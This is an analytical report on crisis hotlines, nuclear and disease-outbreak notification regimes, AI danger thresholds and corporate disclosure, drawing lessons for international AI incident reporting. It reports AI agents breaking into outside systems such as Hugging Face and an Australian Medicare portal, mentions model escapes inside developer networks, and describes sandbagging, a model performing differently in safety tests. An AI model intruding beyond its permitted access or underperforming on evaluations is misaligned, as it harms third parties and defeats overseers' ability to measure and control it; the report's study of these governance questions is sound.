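On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. According to the Pentagon, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. The refusal was deliberate and also a form of protest: China's defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

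Some Chinese officials and scholars object more generally to crisis channels. They argue that a reliable one would make the United States more willing to send ships and spy planes close to China, just as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. If a channel halves the chance that an encounter ends in a fight but doubles the number of encounters, the total risk is unchanged.

The argument that crisis channels encourage risky flights is sound, but there is little evidence that the effect is large enough to matter. The United States flew near China before the 2001 collision, when it could not count on China to answer its calls, and resumed the flights soon afterwards. The argument also applies more strongly to a hotline alone than to something like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which also limits dangerous conduct. More fundamentally, China wants the flights to stop, and a crisis channel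 cannot resolve that dispute.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes a planned AI incident channel between the two countries. The channel will face the same problem if either government treats answering as a concession.

### Regular lists and a stray missile

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. The exchanges have continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and several later crises. The lists could be used to choose targets, but each country probably knew about most of the other's sites already, and each decides which of its own to include. In the first year, each reportedly suspected the other of leaving out a uranium enrichment plant. The exchange keeps the two countries communicating regularly, but it doesn't prove that the lists are complete.

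On 9 March 2022, an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. The two armies had a hotline, but India gave Pakistan no timely warning over it. Pakistan's military made the incident public on 10 March. India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, calling it an accident caused by a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

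The hotline was working, but someone on the Indian side had to decide to use it, perhaps before anyone knew what had happened, and doing so would certainly have been embarrassing. A 2007 agreement required India and Pakistan to tell each other about accidents relating to nuclear weapons, but it did not clearly cover an unarmed missile. A Pakistani radar operator could not have seen that the missile was unarmed.

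### When the sender accuses the recipient

The messages that worked best in these cases revealed few secrets and concerned something that the recipient could check and that neither side wanted to lead to war. Apart from the 1967 exchanges, they mostly passed between officers or officials who were already in regular contact.

In 2013 the United States and Russia extended this practice to cyber incidents. They agreed to send notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and to open a telephone line between senior security officials in the White House and the Kremlin. These channels were meant to let either government ask about an attack that seemed to come from the other country before deciding whether to retaliate.

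On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the channel through the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The Russians understood the message, but it was an accusation, and Moscow denied responsibility for the hacking that American intelligence agencies had attributed to it. Russian leaders already knew what their own services had done, so an American message could not correct a mistake as it could in 1967, when Kosygin could check with his own navy about the American carriers. To prove the charge to anyone else, Washington would have had to reveal some of its intelligence sources.

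American officials reported no sign that hackers had altered votes on election day. The warning may have helped, or Russia may never have planned to alter votes.

It is just as hard to know how often other channels have prevented a crisis. Simon and Simon count 11 known times a leader used the hotline during the Cold War, but scholars can readily access only the messages from 1967. The naval reviews were private. Refused calls, however, often become public because the caller complains, so the published record may make crisis channels look less useful than they are.

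## Do states report their own accidents when reporting is costly?

Norway lost nothing by announcing its rocket, but a government that reports a reactor accident or an epidemic may lose trade, tourists and prestige, so it has a reason to wait in case the problem goes away. Mengesha nevertheless proposes the reporting systems for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks as models for AI. The International Health Regulations require governments to pass on warnings within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives them a standard vocabulary for describing incidents. Each system owes much of its present form to a case in which a government withheld news of an accident or outbreak.

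### How Sweden found out about Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On Monday morning, employees set off radiation monitors at the gate of Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant north of Stockholm. They had walked across open ground, and the plant's own reactors showed no leak, which suggested that the radiation had come from elsewhere.

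The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the next few hours. At 12:15 a defence research institute heard about the suspected leak at Forsmark. It ran a network of air samplers designed to verify nuclear test bans and analysed the sample it had just taken in Stockholm. The ratios between the radioactive substances showed that a reactor accident had happened. Weather data showed the air had come from the direction of Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. the defence institute had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

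Scandinavian governments demanded an explanation, and for six hours Moscow denied that anything had happened, according to Time. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, a Soviet newsreader read a four-sentence announcement.

Mikhail Gorbachev's government maintained that it had published information about the accident as soon as it could confirm it. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported in June that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, had known more than it disclosed. The leaders were evidently weighing what to tell each audience. In minutes published by the National Security Archive, one member suggests giving special information to friendly countries that bought Soviet reactors, while Gorbachev wants to inform the Soviet public first.

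The Swedish measurements probably forced the announcement, since Moscow could hardly go on denying a cloud that several countries were measuring. Sweden could have detected the cloud sooner. Some of its 25 permanent radiation stations had registered a rise on Sunday, but the authorities only began collecting the stations' data systematically on Monday, after the alarm at Forsmark.

### What the nuclear convention leaves out

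Governments drafted a treaty on early warning in four months and adopted it in September 1986. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. The state must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. Each member must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

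The convention therefore covers roughly the accidents that foreign instruments would detect anyway. If the effects stay within its borders, a state "may" notify others but does not have to. Each state judges for itself whether its accident qualifies, as under the American-Soviet agreement of 1971, and the convention sets no deadline in hours. Members may refuse in advance to let arbitrators or the International Court of Justice settle their disputes.

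The convention does not apply to nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, 1986). After other governments objected, the five recognised nuclear powers pledged to disclose weapons accidents too, but only those that seemed likely to affect a neighbouring country.

Since 1990 governments have also used an international scale for nuclear events. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. An official who hears that an event abroad is a level 2 can tell that it is far less severe than Chernobyl, which was a 7. But the country where the event happens sets the rating. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then at 5, and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the accident began. Japan was not necessarily hiding the severity, because the operators themselves did not know what was happening inside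 the reactors.

States do not always admit an accident even when other countries detect it. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant there was the source. The amounts were too small to harm anyone in the rest of Europe, which probably made it easier for Russia to wait until the questions stopped.

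### Eighty-seven days of SARS

China later dated the start of the epidemic of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, to 16 November 2002. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of it through an automated system that scans online media, which picked up signs of a flu outbreak in southern China on 27 November. WHO asked the Chinese government about the outbreak, and the government dismissed the request.

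WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after newspapers in Hong Kong had reported an unusual pneumonia. The next day China reported 300 cases and five deaths and stressed that the outbreak was under control. Later that month a doctor carried the disease from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and infected international travellers. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* gives the eventual total as more than 8,000 infections in 29 countries.

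WHO had a warning within two weeks but had no authority to publish it without China's consent. The health regulations then in force covered only a short list of known diseases, so they did not clearly require China to report a new one.

China's fear of the consequences was realistic. Its hotels lost 80% of their guests during the epidemic, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that states conceal outbreaks because other states cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive restrictions once they learn of an outbreak. This is another example of Fearon's commitment problem. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, 47 states imposed restrictions on trade and travel against WHO's advice, according to Worsnop (2016) in *Domestic politics and the WHO’s International Health Regulations*. She argues that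 governments do this to protect themselves politically at home, so a country that reports an outbreak cannot count on foreign governments to follow medical advice.

Local officials can also hide an outbreak from the national government, which then cannot report it. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, an epidemiologist recalls a town that did not want to declare a cholera outbreak because it depended on tourism.

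### Two yeses and 24 hours

In 2005 governments approved revised International Health Regulations, which replaced the short list with a decision tool when they took effect in June 2007. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. For anything else, officials ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

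Under the International Health Regulations, governments use four questions to decide whether they must report an outbreak to the World Health Organization. The fourth is whether there is a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions. Fear of these restrictions is the usual motive for hiding an outbreak, but under the regulations the risk counts as a reason to report it. Governments have 24 hours to report, but that period starts only when officials have finished their assessment, so a government can gain time by assessing slowly.

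WHO may now act on unofficial sources, such as press reports. It first asks the government to verify the information. If the government does not cooperate, WHO may tell other states what it knows if the risk is large enough to justify doing so. After consulting a committee of experts, its director-general can also declare an international emergency without the affected country's consent.

Much of the resulting reporting is routine. WHO's *Surveillance in emergencies* mentions that Cambodia notified WHO of 11 human cases of H5N1 bird flu in the first half of 2025. WHO can post such news on a site for national health officials before it informs the public, which gives governments some time to prepare.

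### What makes a government report?

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) used meningitis reports from 54 African countries to test whether incentives affect reporting. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccination that many could not afford. Its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries with meningitis, so a country that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its own people. The incentive reversed in 1996, when WHO and its partners began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

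Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5% of the countries, or almost three, stopped reporting any cases each year. Once countries could get vaccine by reporting cases, an additional 6.2% started reporting each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no significant change.

Reporting fell most steeply outside the "meningitis belt", where epidemics are common. Countries inside the belt could hardly have claimed to have no cases. This pattern also makes it less likely that the vaccination rule simply prevented outbreaks, because that should have reduced reports inside the belt too. But WHO standardised meningitis reporting at about the time the vaccine scheme began, which may explain part of the later rise, and Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that a study of this kind cannot prove causation. The study also measures whether a country reported any cases in a year, not how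 many days it waited to report them.

Ge studies how the threat of exposure, rather than the promise of help, affects whether governments report disease outbreaks. Her data cover WHO's published outbreak reports on 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. She expects governments on bad terms with the United States and its allies to hide more outbreaks than others do, because they are likely to face travel bans and receive little aid. She also expects these governments to report more once WHO can publish without their consent, since they would face the bans either way.

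She measures political distance by how much a country's votes at the United Nations differ from those of the United States. After the reform, reports rose more for countries more distant from the United States. For each additional point of distance on her scale, the number of reports (plus one) grew by an extra 8 to 38%, depending on what she controls for. Distance from China or Russia had no such effect.

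The result held when Ge removed the additional reports that showed no sign of the government's cooperation, which might have appeared only because WHO no longer needed permission. The study is still a working paper, and it dates the reform to 2005, when governments approved it, rather than 2007, when it took effect. Governments had also just learned from SARS that outbreaks are hard to hide, which may have led them to report more.

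The two studies fit a simple calculation. Suppose a report brings restrictions that cost B and help worth H. If the government keeps quiet, outsiders find out with probability q. It then suffers the same restrictions, loses reputation worth R and gets no help. Leaving aside the harm from the disease itself, reporting pays when

q ≥ (B − H) / (B + R)

With illustrative values of B = 10, H = 2 and R = 2, the government reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 67%. If the value of help (H) rises to 6, a 33% chance is enough. A state is therefore more likely to report an accident when it expects outsiders to find out anyway and when reporting brings help as well as punishment.

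Some delays have mundane causes, so a late report does not prove concealment. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* examined 12,166 outbreaks of bird flu in Europe, where governments have much experience of the disease. Governments reported 74% of the outbreaks within a week, but 10% took more than 45 days to report, and the delay varied with the day of the week.

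### The early record of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 health authorities in Wuhan posted a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases, about three weeks after the earliest known patients fell ill. WHO's office in China found the notice online. WHO asked Beijing for information on 1 January 2020 and received some on 3 January.

Later delays are also well documented. Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues, and a Chinese government inquiry later called the reprimand improper. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome several days before a team of scientists published it on 11 January. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

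The dispute is about what China's national leaders knew and intended. American officials have accused them of deliberately hiding how contagious the COVID-19 virus was, while China says it reported promptly. The allegation that the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory also remains unproven. WHO's advisory group on the virus's origins said in 2025 that China had not supplied the information needed to assess this allegation.

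The first public notice came much faster than in 2003, as we would expect if outbreaks had become harder to hide. But WHO's new power helped only with information that someone had already let out, and WHO could not make a laboratory publish a genome.

### Samples for vaccines

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with WHO's laboratories. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford, and an Australian company had already worked on such a vaccine. Indonesia was not hiding the disease, which had killed more people there than almost anywhere else.

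The Regulations require states to share information about an outbreak but do not clearly require them to share samples of the virus, so they did not settle the matter. Critics rightly replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, but Indonesia had little else to bargain with. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework under which companies that use the shared flu samples contribute money and promise some vaccines or other products. This raises H in the calculation above.

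Countries had the same dispute again after COVID-19. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules for exchanging pathogen samples in return for vaccines and other benefits to later talks. Health Policy Watch called those rules the agreement's last outstanding piece.

The latest amendments to the Regulations, which governments adopted in June 2024, took effect in September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", require each state to designate an authority to carry out the Regulations, and promise poorer countries better access to medical products and funds. They add no penalty for reporting late. The United States rejected them in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty.

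### Would anyone abroad notice an AI incident?

Mengesha thinks these systems would be difficult to copy for AI because AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a reactor accident or an outbreak. A cyber incident might disable the safety controls of a biology laboratory, for instance, and psychological harm to users might build up slowly. The disease regulations partly address this, since their four questions work even for a disease that nobody has named yet. For AI, states could similarly assess whether an incident was serious and unexpected, whether it could spread to systems in other countries, and whether another government might take it for an attack. But nobody has a baseline for AI agents comparable to what epidemiologists know about normal pneumonia levels in January.

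Discovery is the bigger problem. If an AI agent broke into a foreign hospital, the hospital's logs might record the intrusion without showing which model did it or whether a person had ordered it, especially if the agent worked through rented computers in a third country. The Swedes could identify a reactor accident from one air filter and use the wind to narrow down the site, but investigators have no equally reliable way to identify an AI model.

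An alarming test result, or an escape that stays within the developer's own network, may leave no trace abroad. This may help explain why so many of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of public view. Flaws in a released model are easier to find because people in other countries can test it themselves.

For incidents inside a company, the chance of discovery, q, is low. H is also low, because a government that admits an incident would receive nothing comparable to subsidised vaccine. A duty to notify within 24 hours would therefore change little. Foreign victims could raise q by pooling their logs, much as Sweden combined filters, weather data and radiation stations that it had set up for other purposes. Someone would also need the authority to publish the result over the objections of the company's home government, and no international body has that authority for AI.

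## Have governments and companies agreed on danger thresholds for AI?

Governments and companies have not agreed on common danger thresholds for AI. Many leading developers have published thresholds, but each wrote its own, and the governments that planned to work out shared ones have not done so. In public health, by contrast, every government answers the same four questions before sending an outbreak notice, so health officials in other countries can interpret it.

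### From Seoul to New Delhi

At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, including thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

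The companies could choose their own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They would also give those actors details that were too sensitive to publish, but no one promised to share anything with a rival government.

The next day, 27 countries and the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The United States signed, but China did not. The signatories planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They named two dangers in particular: models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this was the first time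 countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

Governments set no thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the declaration contained too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed another declaration. This declaration was voluntary, dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and also contained no thresholds.

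Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the Paris summit, according to MLex (2025), but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories in its undated *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but none from the three Chinese companies. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

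The most detailed Chinese thresholds are in a framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. The Chinese government is extending its general emergency plan to advanced AI. The plan's four phases are prevent, warn, respond and recover. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the mechanisms for the first two phases were still under development, and Western companies' frameworks would fit them well. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements by Chinese officials, but none specifies which capabilities in a model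 would trigger a warning.

### One danger, many definitions

The definitions are easiest to compare for chemical and biological weapons, which nearly all the frameworks cover. Most of the table comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the rest comes from Anthropic's newer levels and the Shanghai framework.

| Who set it | What counts as crossing the threshold |
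|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model meaningfully helps a novice with a basic technical background create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | It significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons |
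| Anthropic, CB-2 | It significantly helps more capable groups make and use new kinds of weapons |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | It helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Shanghai framework | Yellow and red lines, which take account of who might misuse the model and where it is in use |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed level: developers must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached |
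| California's SB 53 | No fixed level: developers must publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk |

The European code and California's SB 53 require developers to explain their thresholds but let them choose the levels. Governments and companies also differ on how much harm is too much. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

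Companies also use different labels for the same level of danger. Suppose a model makes it much easier for an unskilled person to produce and use a known biological weapon, but cannot help experts invent a new one. Microsoft would rate this model "critical", whereas under OpenAI's definitions it would be only "High".

Two developers could also run identical tests and disagree because they compare the results with different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 15% with today's public tools, and 20% with the new model. The model quadruples the success rate relative to OpenAI's baseline, but raises it by only a third relative to Amazon's. Amazon's baseline also rises whenever anyone releases a better model,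 so a series of small improvements could add up to a large danger without any model crossing the threshold.

Test results also depend on how the developer tests. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A company that tested the finished product with its safeguards on would probably record a much lower score. xAI's threshold for biology and chemistry is unusually precise, requiring that the model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. But this measures how often the model complies, so a model that could explain how to make a weapon would pass if it reliably refused.

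Finally, people have to interpret the test scores. At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. That is reasonable when tests are unreliable, but it makes the company's decisions hard for outsiders to predict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies' frameworks and found them too vague for readers to predict what the companies would do. The median score was 18%, and a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

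### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had nearly finished, had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No model had reached the company's Critical level before. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported restrictions on what most customers could do with it.

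An official in London or Beijing could learn from this how OpenAI rated Astra, but not how Astra compared with other companies' models. Google DeepMind had a single level for cyber attacks, again defined by added harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy at the end of 2025 had no fixed cyber threshold. Anthropic said the right level was not yet clear and promised to investigate models with advanced hacking abilities. The same model could therefore have been rated Critical by one company and investigated by another.

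OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, when the company already suspected that Astra was Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was on hold, though smaller-scale training continued.

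These measures were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. A company that declares its own model dangerous and pays for such measures is more believable than one that declares its model safe. But a "Critical" rating also advertises a model's abilities, and the same company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, reached the verdict and decided how to respond.

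### If a rival goes ahead anyway

A company that stops at its threshold may lose business to one that does not, and some frameworks take this into account. OpenAI's lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stricter.

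Anthropic had a similar clause. Mengesha thinks commitments should be conditional and transparent. He says such a rule is both, but that it loosens a commitment without making anyone safer. One argument for the clause is that a careful company can do little to reduce a danger that its competitor has already created.

The clause depends on knowing the competitor's safeguards, which competitors tend to hide. Suppose two companies' safeguards both rate 8 out of 10, but each company underestimates the other's by two points. The first believes its rival is at 6 and lowers its own safeguards to 7. The second then believes the first is at 5 and drops to 6, and so on. OpenAI's other conditions should slow this decline, especially the duty to publish evidence, which would give the rival a chance to correct the mistake, though only by revealing more about its own security.

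In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause development of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

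Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute calls for reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments". Critics can also point out that a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and that Anthropic dropped its promise for that case.

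Kaplan's argument is serious. In the models of Roussel and colleagues, the same reasoning leads both states to race when neither trusts the other to pause. But the new condition is hard to apply, because a company has to know that it is well ahead before it will pause, and its rivals have reasons to hide or exaggerate their progress. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would ever have to pause, and none would if the race were close.

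One company can still pause on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company had paused some internal training and held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. One of its unreleased models had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI was responding to an embarrassing incident as well as a threshold. It had also not promised to wait for anyone else. This shows that a leading developer can withstand a short pause, but not necessarily a long one.

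### Does it help to know where the danger starts?

In the climate experiment that Mengesha cites, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had students play for real money in groups of ten. In one version the threshold for the common fund was exactly 150 units. In others it was a random number within a range, the widest being 100 to 200. The players could propose a target and make non-binding pledges beforehand.

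Groups that knew the threshold exactly, or nearly so, often reached it, while those facing a wide range almost always failed. A simple example shows why. Suppose each player loses 15 if the group misses the threshold and gives up 1 for each unit contributed. If the group is one unit short of a known threshold, a player who adds that unit avoids losing 15. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of 100 units, an extra unit reduces the chance of missing it by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the contributor and 1.5 to the group of ten as a whole. The group would therefore gain from a contribution that no member wants to make. With these numbers, a selfish player contributes only if the range is narrower than 15 units.

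AI developers are in the same position as the groups with a wide range. Even if two governments agreed on a number, each might still expect to get away with going slightly past it. Better research could narrow the range, but some of the most useful evidence is in test results that developers keep private.

The game also differs from AI because its players add their contributions together. The AI problem is harder in this respect, since a single careless developer could cause a disaster despite everyone else's restraint. But far fewer parties have to agree than in climate negotiations, and they can decide for themselves what happens when someone crosses an agreed line. If a rival can see this happen and has promised to respond, crossing the line has a known consequence, even though the point at which AI becomes dangerous remains uncertain. For a red line to work this way, the parties must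 define it precisely and be able to detect violations.

### Should governments fix red lines now?

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. They argued mainly that AI might soon become much harder for governments to control. With precise lines, each government would also know when its rival was obliged to act, and companies would find it harder to lower their own thresholds under competitive pressure.

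Some Chinese scholars also want agreed limits. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so China and the United States need to identify red lines that both can accept. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement limits how states use AI but doesn't restrict how capable a model may become.

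An earlier attempt to limit AI capabilities was too vague to settle whether a system complies. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able, on its own, to carry out cyber attacks that cause serious financial losses. OpenAI's description of Astra's abilities suggests that it exceeds this limit. But OpenAI could answer that the version it released has safeguards against such attacks, and the scientists did not say whether the limit applies to a system with safeguards.

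A more precise line would settle that question, but developers could more easily tune a model to fall just short of it. The model might also do this itself. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging" as a risk the company is studying. A model that sandbags performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use.

Precise thresholds also go out of date. One critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company's Critical threshold for cyber attacks sounded "extremely high". Astra reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published that version of the framework. A treaty would be much slower to change than a company document. The superpowers took 16 years to settle how to verify a limit of 150 kilotons, even though they already understood the unit.

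Because a model's danger is hard to measure, governments have tried using the computing power that trained it as a proxy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that American and European rules and a draft Chinese AI law all took this approach. A common threshold was 10²⁶ calculations. Computing power can be counted, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards.

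But computing power is an unreliable guide to danger. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need a quarter as many in two years and fall well below the limit. To keep catching the same dangerous ability, governments would have to lower the limit over time, but the 10²⁶ figure was meant to rise so that it would apply only to the few largest models.

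The objections apply more strongly to a treaty that fixes a single test score or amount of computing than to an agreement that defines a few dangerous abilities in words and revises the tests for them every year. The EU code already does something like this by requiring each developer to define a tier of risk that its model has not yet reached. Rivals could adopt the same rule without first agreeing on how dangerous today's models are, but they would still need a way to check each other's results.

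## Why do AI companies delay or limit what they disclose?

Before a government can warn another about an AI incident, it usually has to hear about it from the company involved. Triolo told VOA that one government would probably notify the other if an AI agent broke into websites in the United States or China. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian website. Australia is a close American ally, but its government heard about the break-in 84 days later, when OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

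### What a company stands to lose

Most of the reasons for keeping quiet apply even to companies that take safety seriously. When a company tells a victim about a breach, it creates a written admission that the victim's lawyers or a prosecutor can use later, so its lawyers have reason to advise saying little until it knows exactly what happened. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, fifteen American states told it to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

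An admission can also lower a company's value just before it sells shares. If bad news took 1% off a company worth $500 billion, its owners would lose $5 billion, whereas California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for failing to report an incident. Securities law gives companies a reason to disclose, because investors can sue a company that hid a serious risk from them. Companies are unlikely to admit that they stayed silent because of a share sale, so it is hard to tell how much this motive contributed to the delays of 2026.

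Disclosure can also lead to new rules. The breach in Australia gave the Australian government another argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. But a company that expects regulation anyway may prefer rules that bind its competitors too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

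An incident report can give away trade secrets as well. In its first account of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI (2026) had to mention an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so competitors learned that such a model existed. A report can also help attackers if it describes an unpatched flaw.

Competition law makes companies wary of talking to each other. Antitrust authorities may see an exchange of release dates or development plans as a step towards a cartel. An agreement to hold back any model that reaches a certain test score would restrict supply, whatever its purpose. A 2015 US law protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, but it may not cover reports of how a model behaved in a test. Congress also wrote the law to expire after ten years and has had to extend it.

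Finally, companies owe their customers confidentiality, and the victims of an incident may themselves want it kept quiet. Services Australia, which ran the breached website, wanted publicity no more than OpenAI did. Its head of information security told a minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

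### Four incidents in 2026

| Affected party (developer) | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer told the affected party | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Weekend of 11 July | 19–20 July | About 20 July, but Hugging Face had already detected it | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI named its models on 21 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
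| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |

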